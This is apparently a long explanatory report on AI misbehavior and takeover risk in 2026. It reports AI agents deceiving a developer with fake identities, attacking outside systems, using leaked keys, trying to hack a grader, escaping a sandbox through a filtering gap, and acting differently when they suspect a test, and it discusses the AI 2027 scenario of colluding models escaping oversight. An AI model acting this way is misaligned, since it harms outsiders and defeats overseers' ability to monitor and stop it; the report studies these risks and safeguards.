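By contrast, the rate for Anthropic's models fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, which the company released within about three months. If better training caused the drop, it is good evidence that developers can correct this kind of fault quickly once they know about it.

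Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model matches or beats Mythos 5 across the company's own cybersecurity tests, so capable agents don't inevitably attack outsiders. If the improvement in behavior is real, it also counts against the view that training leaves a machine's conduct more or less to chance, which the theorems about randomly drawn goals can seem to suggest. But 0.3% is still about one run in 300, which could add up to many incidents because people run these agents in enormous numbers.

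### Whether the tests are to blame

Critics can fairly say that AISI's test made misbehavior more likely. The institute asked a model to hack, gave it internet access, switched off safeguards and did not tell it to avoid manipulating people. It also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, which it said "pushed" the models toward more transgressive methods. AISI conceded that its choices had enabled the behavior to some degree.

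This explains why the model looked for another way in, but it doesn't excuse using fake identities against a stranger. A person hired for a hacking exercise would be expected to know not to do that without being told. Real work also often involves impossible tasks and incomplete instructions. METR's database leaves out tests designed to elicit misbehavior, and it still contains many incidents.

The objection applies much more strongly to the percentages. Mythos 5's 60% is its rate in scenarios modeled on a known failure, after earlier attempts at the task had failed. We can infer almost nothing from it about how often the same model would attack someone during a routine task, such as organizing a spreadsheet. Comparisons between models in the same scenarios are more reliable, as long as the models are equally likely to treat the scenarios as real.

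### Models that notice a test

A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than it would in reality, because it expects no one to get hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate how often it would act the same way toward real people.

A model may behave better than usual when it thinks it is being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered it far more often. The fall from 60% to almost nothing could therefore reflect better conduct or better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says that the model is much less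 likely than recent ones to act outside its boundaries, but it bases this on simulated scenarios, which the model may also have recognized as tests.

An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that this share rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and acting with little supervision.

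Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behavior in a simulation seriously even when the model says its surroundings are fake. Models sometimes make the same claim about real settings, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked a real developer while insisting that the developer was simulated. The same researchers report that OpenAI examined traffic from real work inside the company and found that in 0.76% of it, its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation.

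Researchers learn that a model suspects it is being tested mainly from the reasoning it writes out before acting. That reasoning may be incomplete, so a model that never mentions a test may still have noticed one. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterward what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers said that it was at least partly a test of alignment.

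### Goals that outlast a task

Despite these doubts, the record shows that some AI agents will deceive people and attack strangers' systems to finish a job, even when nobody asked them to and their makers strongly object. In 2021, Carlsmith could only predict such behavior.

None of these cases clearly shows an agent seeking power for its own sake or pursuing a stable long-term goal. Everything Mythos 5 did to the developer was a step toward the flag, and Järviniemi and colleagues think its motive was probably to complete its assigned task. An agent with a stable long-term goal might pursue the same unapproved aim through many unrelated tasks, for example, or accept a worse score to secure computing power it had no use for at the time.

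They also don't rule out that some model has such a goal, since a model that had one might hide it. Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", arguing that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, examined that argument on its blog. By September Anthropic was less confident about its models in general. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because of the incidents.

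The cases provide even less evidence about whether an agent could take over. Most of the agents worked where people had relaxed the usual defenses or weren't watching closely, and the best-documented attack failed when a software project did not accept a piece of code.

However, whether an agent only exceeds its permissions or also seeks power may depend on the size of its task. An agent trying to win a capture-the-flag exercise needed one developer to trust it, but an agent told to maximize a company's profits over ten years could use almost any amount of money and influence. If it were as careless of outsiders as Mythos 5 was, it might seek power without wanting it for its own sake.

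## What a takeover would need, and where people could stop it

An AI system that sought power, or that disregarded people enough to take whatever its task seemed to require, would still be a program running on somebody else's computers. To take over, it would need computers that its owners couldn't switch off, money, human helpers, a lasting supply of chips and electricity, and a way to survive once people noticed and fought back.

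Computers may be the easiest of these to get. In September 2026 OpenAI rated the hacking ability of its model Astra "Critical", the first time it had given a model that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Defenders can use the same skills to find flaws and fix them before any attacker, human or machine, can exploit them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give the people who protect computers an advantage.

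An AI system with money could probably hire people to help it, since many people already work online for clients they have never met. It could earn the money through freelance projects or steal it by hacking, if it had those skills. Physical production is much harder. Software can copy itself in minutes, but a chip factory takes years to build and depends on suppliers all over the world. A machine that defeated humanity would soon stop working if it couldn't replace its worn-out chips.

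### A lead that nobody could overcome

To take over, an AI system would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. Being the most capable system in the world isn't enough. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it still couldn't dictate to the Soviet Union.

The value of a lead depends on how fast the leader is progressing. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that make a year's worth of progress in AI research every week. At that speed, a company one month ahead of its rivals has a lead equal to about four years of ordinary research. At the ordinary speed, a rival can catch up before the leader has done much with its lead. The case for a decisive advantage therefore depends heavily on recursive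 self-improvement, and the evidence about that conflicts. In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own work. A month earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer.

One system may also not be far ahead of the others. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), puts two strong companies only a month behind the leader, because several companies were close together at the start of 2026. Rival systems might keep each other in check, as rival countries sometimes do, or they might join forces against people, as they do in *AI 2027*.

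### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its AI research. Its model Agent-4 is misaligned and sabotages research that might expose it. An older model detects that something is wrong, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and by 2030 nearly everyone is dead. In the "slowdown" ending, the company holds back and people stay in control. The order of events matters more here than the dates, which the group has since revised.

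After the vote, the race ending depends on six steps.

| Step | What has to be true | Argued or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals | Agent-4 can solve an alignment problem that people couldn't | Mostly assumed, from 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed |
| Agent-5 escapes oversight | The company relies on weaker or colluding models to watch it | Argued |
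| Politicians and generals give it authority | It lobbies well, and they fear China | Argued |
| It acquires a robot economy | Factories can build more factories very quickly | Argued, from rough comparisons |
| It makes a secret deal with DeepCent's AI | That AI is misaligned too, and each can check that the other keeps its word | Deal argued, misalignment assumed |
| Their joint successor, Consensus-1, kills almost everyone | Its weapons work, people have no defense, and it has no use for them | Mostly assumed |

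The political steps in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario are more believable than a summary makes them sound. Agent-5 gives officials excellent advice, trades favors and makes sure that no alarming evidence appears. It doesn't need to be able to talk anyone into anything, and Kokotajlo and colleagues aren't sure that any machine could. They think the story would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, since the people it is persuading already want to believe it is safe.

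The factories are harder to believe. By the end of 2028 the story has special economic zones, free of most regulation, producing a million robots a month. Without trade with people, this robot economy would double in size in about a year, and with trade it grows faster. The scenario cites the conversion of whole industries to war production in the 1940s, and the fact that a car factory today can produce about its own weight in cars in less than a year. But building cars is much easier than building car factories, and a car factory buys its steel, chips and electricity. The timing is also tight. If the robot economy began at 1% of the size of the human one and doubled every year, it would take more than six and a half years to catch up, and the story allows about two years between the first zones and the killing. Faster doubling would close that gap, and a machine might need only an economy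 that could run without us, even if it were smaller than ours.

The scenario makes two assumptions before it reaches the vote. First, it picks one guess about Agent-4's goals to make the story concrete, and acknowledges that researchers have reached no consensus on what goals such systems would have. Second, it assumes that Agent-4 thinks in a form people can't read. The scenario says its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if AI systems that automate research still reason in mostly honest English. In 2026, researchers could still learn a good deal from the reasoning that leading models wrote out.

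Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the last step. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), he argues that a world able to build such weapons would also have defenses far beyond today's, and that only one side in the story gets the new powers. He wants people to have their own loyal AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario, answers in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that in the race ending, humanity never works out how to make loyal AI. That answer fits the story, but it means the defenders lose because of an assumption made much earlier. Buterin's objection still applies to any world in which some AI systems do what people ask.

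Pinker opened his November essay by quoting the passage about the killing, under the heading "Really? Really?" The takeover is long over by then. According to the scenario, December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future, more than two years before anyone dies. Someone who thinks the biological weapons are absurd therefore has a reason to doubt the extinction but not the earlier loss of control.

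### Amodei's worry about the internet

In September 2026, Amodei described a much smaller takeover in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). A group of OpenAI agents had hacked into Hugging Face that summer. He wrote that they had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but he worried that within six to twelve months another swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers that obey an attacker. He added that this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the damage could grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

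He feared this from a swarm more capable than OpenAI's agents and similarly misaligned, but he was not predicting that it would happen. Whether anyone builds such a swarm depends partly on what companies do in the meantime. Even the damage he feared would be less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's power-seeking premise.

A hostile system that controlled the internet would have computers and probably money, but it would not gain any factories, and people would still run the power stations. They could disconnect and wipe the machines it occupied, though this would cause enormous disruption. If the system had copies in enough places, and hospitals and banks couldn't work without those machines, people might hesitate for a long time. Such a standoff would be a disaster and might help the system prepare for a takeover, but it would be a takeover only if the system could keep people from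 ever recovering.

### The argument that people would have many chances to stop it

Many critics accept that a hostile superintelligence would be dangerous but think people would have plenty of chances to stop it. Pinker, for example, writes in *Enlightenment Now* that anyone can imagine a malevolent, all-powerful, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer", and that the simple way to deal with the threat is not to build one.

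In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay for Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that AI depends on people to mine metals, ship goods, build chip factories, lay cables and keep power stations running. A superintelligence would presumably know this and protect people, because it would need them as we need the plants that produce our oxygen. Only a fully automated economy would make people dispensable, and every major step towards one would give them time to reconsider. They also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. The spread of plants in the late Devonian period probably helped to cause a mass extinction, and many of the animals that died were likely more intelligent than plants.

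Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI system trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, though mainly through people misusing it.

Swoboda and colleagues put these ideas together as one argument:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
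2. The checkpoints include people's decisions to build it, to give up control of the resources it needs, to automate the economy fully, and to let it have weapons of mass destruction. They also include people's ability to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

People can therefore prevent the catastrophe by deciding well, but only if they notice the opportunities to intervene and want to use them. The race ending of *AI 2027* has many such opportunities. The committee votes, China offers a treaty to pause, and generals decide to take people out of military decisions. Each time, somebody could stop but decides not to because a rival is close behind.

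Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after superintelligence are weak. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, and gain control of weapons by hacking. It would expect people to try to shut it down, so it would already have copied itself elsewhere or embedded itself so deeply in power grids and banks that shutting it down would do terrible harm.

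This reply is convincing about money, persuasion and hacking, but less so about chip factories, because intelligence alone can't produce chips. A better answer to Richards and colleagues is that a machine could depend on people and still rule them. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved, and farmers depend on their cattle. A machine that needed human miners would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to let them vote. Its dependence on industry is therefore a good argument against early extinction but a poor one against takeover.

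Deciding not to build the system, the earlier checkpoint, looks more useful, but only if people can recognize a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people can do either. New abilities in AI models have surprised their developers, and methods for looking inside models can produce plausible but misleading explanations. When an open letter in March 2023 asked AI companies to pause for six months, none did.

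### What happened at the checkpoints in 2026

By late 2026 nobody in a position to follow Pinker's advice not to build a Doomsday Computer was following it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", while asking for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first, though he did want to slow down. Part of the trouble is that developers believe they can make their products safe, so they don't think they are building a Doomsday Computer. The disagreement is about whether they are right.

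People were also giving AI agents access to accounts without treating it as a checkpoint. Meta offered an agent that shops for its users, but according to a TechSpot headline, Amazon had blocked it and planned to block Google's and OpenAI's too. So a large company can block agents. But agents also find access that nobody meant to give them. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used developer keys they had found online to get data from the US Census Bureau, and that the attack on Hugging Face involved compromised accounts on four services.

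A fully automated economy was a long way off. People still mined the metals, built the data centers and repaired the power lines, so Richards and colleagues' argument largely held on this point.

On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI was working on a question in what should have been a closed environment. It found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Then the automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot. Schmidt was right that people would notice and turn it off. But this model was only looking for help with its question, and two and a half hours would be a long time for a model that was skilled at hacking and trying to copy itself.

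In November OpenAI described new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that the company now trains its models offline, stops a job automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is a large improvement, but the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. In September a person took up to 18 minutes to acknowledge the alarm, so the automatic stop matters more. Neither stop will help if a copy of a model is already running on computers that OpenAI doesn't control.

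### Companies that did stop

Two companies held back in 2026, although Swoboda and colleagues had argued that if companies wouldn't pause in 2023, when they had less money to lose, nobody should expect them to act responsibly later.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some of its most advanced training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model had escaped its test environment. The pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, and the company kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. After the September escape, it also suspended all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided to start again from scratch instead of resuming the model that had escaped. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models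 after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company told reporters it expected to "hit pause" again. The pause ended on 1 October.

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Then, at the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

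These real cases of people stopping count against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the committee has worrying evidence but votes to continue because a rival is two months behind. When OpenAI had worrying evidence in September, it stopped even though it had close rivals.

It stopped for less than two weeks, though, and each company decided for itself when to start again. OpenAI's pauses also followed incidents that its staff could see. A model that hid its intentions and waited, as Agent-4 does, would not set off that kind of alarm. Anthropic's delay is more encouraging in this respect because no such alarm prompted it, but the company continued smaller experiments and so kept improving its methods.

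A longer stop would probably need several companies to act together. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting, but that agreement might be hard to reach. Coordination also faced legal difficulties, because competition law exists to stop rival companies agreeing to hold back their products. Public calls for a slowdown had already helped to provoke an antitrust lawsuit, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China, though he had agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI's dangers.

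In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving any of this to the companies. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to go public. If a company can end a pause whenever it likes, the pause is a weak checkpoint, even if the company's managers are sincere.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside research groups, including METR, would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside. Anthropic had begun a similar arrangement. OpenAI had already proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that companies should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. These measures make it more likely that someone will recognize a dangerous system in time, but evaluators who lack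 the power to stop the work can only warn others.

### Whether curbing human failings would be enough

Nearly everything that went wrong in these cases involved a human mistake. Somebody left a gap in a filter, somebody left keys online, and somebody built a shutdown system that didn't shut anything down. Perhaps, then, people should worry less about hostile machines and more about careless or malicious humans. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty, and they reconstruct it roughly as follows:

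1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So they have little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeover.

Frailty here covers designers who don't foresee what their system will do, users who trust it too much or misuse it on purpose, and regulators who are short-sighted or partisan. The argument is appealing because closing security gaps and punishing fraud are worthwhile even if no machine ever seeks power, and people who disagree about superintelligence can work together on both.

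The first problem is the claim that human frailty is always necessary. Suppose several research groups each publish a sensible and harmless result, and a dangerous system becomes possible only when someone combines them. None of the groups seems to have done anything foolish. A defender of the claim can answer that failing to foresee the combination was itself a frailty, but then every harm from technology counts as human frailty if you trace it back far enough. That makes the claim true by definition, and "reduce frailty" is no longer useful as practical advice.

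The advice is useful only if someone says which weaknesses matter, and that requires thinking about how a takeover might happen. In the September escape, for example, the gap in the filtering of address lookups seems minor unless you consider that the program inside might try to get out. Engineers who had never taken that possibility seriously would have had little reason to check for such a gap or build an alarm. So the argument's last step fails even in this case, where its first step holds.

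There is also a limit to how far people can improve. They could not learn from a real takeover as they have from their worst mistakes with other technologies. Swoboda and colleagues point out that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed the danger, disagree so widely about it that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. A plan that relies on people becoming much wiser may fail, which is a reason to want automatic shutdowns and outside checks that still work when somebody makes a mistake.

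## How people could be replaced without a takeover

An automatic shutdown can stop an AI system that does something forbidden, but it doesn't prevent a company from giving its junior employees' work to an AI system, which is legal and often the reason the company bought the system. Horses were replaced as people bought machines to do their work, and by 2026 some people had begun to fear that the same would happen to them.

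### Young mathematicians

After AI systems began settling famous open problems, three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, asked young mathematicians how they felt about it. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that they had planned a small survey of their own department so they could write it a letter. The survey spread to nearly 60 institutions, and 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers answered anonymously. They published the results in late October 2026 as *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*.

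*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% of respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and 9% said it had risen. Roughly three-quarters expected AI to make a tenured job harder to get, and a similar share felt less motivated to do research.

Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) notes that the respondents volunteered, that most worked in the United States, and that the researchers do not present them as a representative sample. People who were upset about AI were probably more likely to fill in the form. The careers question also asked only whether the odds of staying had gone up or down, so someone who went from 95% sure of staying to 90% counts the same as someone about to leave. While 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI,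 only about 8% had decided to. But nearly all the respondents answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, and all answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they may have become more pessimistic since.

Other mathematicians were more cheerful. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an article in Understanding AI, draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia in the summer of 2026. Its reporter was surprised to find many of them optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI "a fantastic tool" for him "at this stage in my career", and uses it for everything from proving theorems to proofreading exams. His career stage matters because students who have to prove theorems to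 get a job are competing with a machine that an established professor can enjoy using.

### The missing office jobs

Employment figures cover far more people than the survey, but their connection to AI is less clear. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. That was 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the gap came from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

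The gap between the trend line and the actual number of jobs does not show what caused it. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a huge hiring spree during the pandemic. AI is unlikely to have started the decline, because ChatGPT was only about five months old in April 2023, and even in October 2025 AI agents failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But AI may have prolonged the decline, since a company can hire fewer people if a tool helps its staff work faster.

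The same researchers have somewhat better evidence from job advertisements. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the broader economy. High interest rates alone would not obviously produce that difference. But some of the industries that adopted AI fastest may also have hired too many people during the pandemic, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of AI either.

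Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, reached a different result in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They identified the occupations most exposed to AI from records of what people ask Claude to do, then compared how wages and employment changed after 2023 in those occupations and in others. Real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the exposed occupations, but they detected no effect on employment through 2025. The lowest-paid workers lost the most, and top earners showed no significant loss. This is hard to reconcile with a shortage of office jobs. The two groups of researchers studied different workers over different periods, so both could be right, but nobody yet knows how many jobs AI has taken.

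Forecasts disagree too, partly because they depend on what machines will learn to do next. *Workforce in motion*, by the consultants Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), forecasts that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. It also estimates that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. Much of the expected growth is in healthcare, construction and management. If machines became good at those jobs as well, displaced workers would have fewer jobs to move into.

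In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for example, agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagree about whether the gains will end up with a few people and whether the labor market will correct itself. They also disagree about whether governments should step in if the change is good for people on average. More data would not end the argument, because this last question is about values.

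### Income, standing and purpose

People who lose work to a machine may lose their income, their standing or their sense of purpose, and compensating them for one of these losses may not make up for the others.

Income is the easiest to replace, at least in principle, because a government can send people money. But money would not solve the mathematicians' whole problem. In their survey, 76.5% of those who answered the question said they would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they were working on, even though their pay would not fall. They wanted to find the answer themselves. Some had stopped telling colleagues about unfinished work for fear that someone would give the problem to an AI model. One described a visitor who heard about a problem the group was still investigating and came back with an AI-generated proof.

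Losing a sense of purpose is a real harm, but people can often find purpose somewhere else. Many retired people do, and amateur chess players still enjoy the game even though a phone can play it better than they can.

Standing includes bargaining power as well as respect, and bargaining power is harder to replace with a payment. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three presidents, who wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to compensate people for lost jobs. He would use revenue from AI to create work in caregiving, education and public services. One of his reasons is that workers with several job offers can demand better wages and conditions. People who live on government payments can't bargain this way because they have no competing offers and no work to withhold.

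Losing bargaining power is bad for one person and can be disastrous for a town. If nearly everyone lost it at once, whole societies might treat people differently.

### Why institutions would stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI system ever tried to seize power.

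Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because these institutions need people to function. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and about 60% of its output goes to pay for labor. A café sells people coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and they need most citizens to obey the law without being forced. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political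 rights.

AI could remove the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at nearly all mental work, including any new work people might move on to. They present a simplified model, drawing on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete. If the model is right, workers could infer very little about what comes later from good wages in the early years.

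Competition then rewards whoever delegates most. A company that has a person check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officers in charge may fear one that has replaced them. The mathematicians are again a small example. More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet according to DeepTech over 60% paid for subscriptions themselves. About 17% of all respondents were spending $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT plan, mostly for fear of falling behind. Nobody ordered them to pay for it, and most of them might have been happier if nobody had used AI.

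People may also stop developing their own abilities before machines have fully caught up. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. If a student gives up mathematics because of what AI might do in five years, the field has one fewer mathematician and depends slightly more on AI.

Culture is the most speculative part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues point out that harmful ideologies have always needed living people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Ideas that AI systems create and pass on to each other would not have that limit. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney widely online, their writing became training material, and later models from other companies were easy to coax into the same behavior.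 The episode did little harm. It shows that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, but it is far from an example of a culture that doesn't need people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't rely on healthy institutions to correct unhealthy ones, the way governments regulate markets, because the unhealthy ones also influence the healthy ones. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape law and public attitudes, and companies that grew rich by replacing workers could do the same. If the government instead taxed those companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government at a time when it depended less on them.

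People could be disempowered in this way even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. No system would be misaligned in the usual sense, so research that makes individual systems obedient would not prevent this outcome.

### A government that can do without wages

A made-up example shows how the incentives change. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on companies. It is considering spending $5 billion a year on schools that would raise wages by a tenth. Years later, AI does most of the work. The government still collects $100 billion, but now $10 billion comes from wages and $90 billion from companies that run AI systems.

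| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | $80 billion | $10 billion |
| Extra revenue if wages rise by a tenth | $8 billion | $1 billion |
| Net gain from the schools | $3 billion | −$4 billion |
| Wage taxes lost if a strike halves wages for a year | $40 billion | $5 billion |

A government that cared only about money would build the schools in the first case and close them in the second. It would also have a strong reason to settle the first strike and could almost ignore the second. Real governments care about other things too, and parents can vote for a party that promises schools. But AI removes the government's financial interest in providing them, leaving parents with only the vote.

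Something similar already happens in what political scientists call rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but very little say in government. Norway also became rich from oil, but it has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. It was a stable democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a change in where a country's money comes from.

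Norway is a weaker test than it looks, though, because most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, and the army still conscripts them. Every oil state has also needed human police and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could replace them too, and provide surveillance good enough to stop a protest before it begins.

### Slow damage and sudden collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different slow route to disaster, called accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with decisive risk, which comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing power.

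Her main example is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids, and surveillance has reduced trust in government. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People might cope with any one of these troubles, but each makes the others harder to deal with, and society collapses after a shock that a healthier one would have survived. She compares the process to the buildup of greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

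Toby Ord has written that a true existential catastrophe is by its nature a single decisive moment. The disagreement may be partly about words, because a slow decline could also pass a point after which recovery is impossible, even if nobody noticed at the time.

A society that prepared for Kasirzadeh's disaster could still miss the one that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Blackouts and mass unemployment are hard to overlook, but gradual disempowerment could come with rapid growth, low crime and efficient public services. In its milder form, people would remain well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the extreme form, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until some couldn't afford necessities, even in a very rich world. This is how Kulveit and colleagues argue that lost influence could lead to extinction, and it is the part of their argument with the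 least evidence.

### Whether people would push back

Damage accumulates only if it outpaces repair. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 points and AI removes 5 points a year. If people restored 4 points a year, the score would halve in fifty years, but if they restored all 5, it would never fall. The forecast depends on how much people repair, which nobody knows.

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both papers neglect people's ability to resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that their feedback loops only make things worse. He says the papers show "a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition", when in reality people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.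 Kasirzadeh likens her scenario to a frog that stays in slowly heating water until it boils, though real frogs generally jump out.

Events in 2026 support Jedlička's view to some extent, since many Americans opposed data centers and politicians responded quickly to Jacob Coxon's resignation. But he also expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause upheavals of its own, which could lead to many outcomes, some of them violent.

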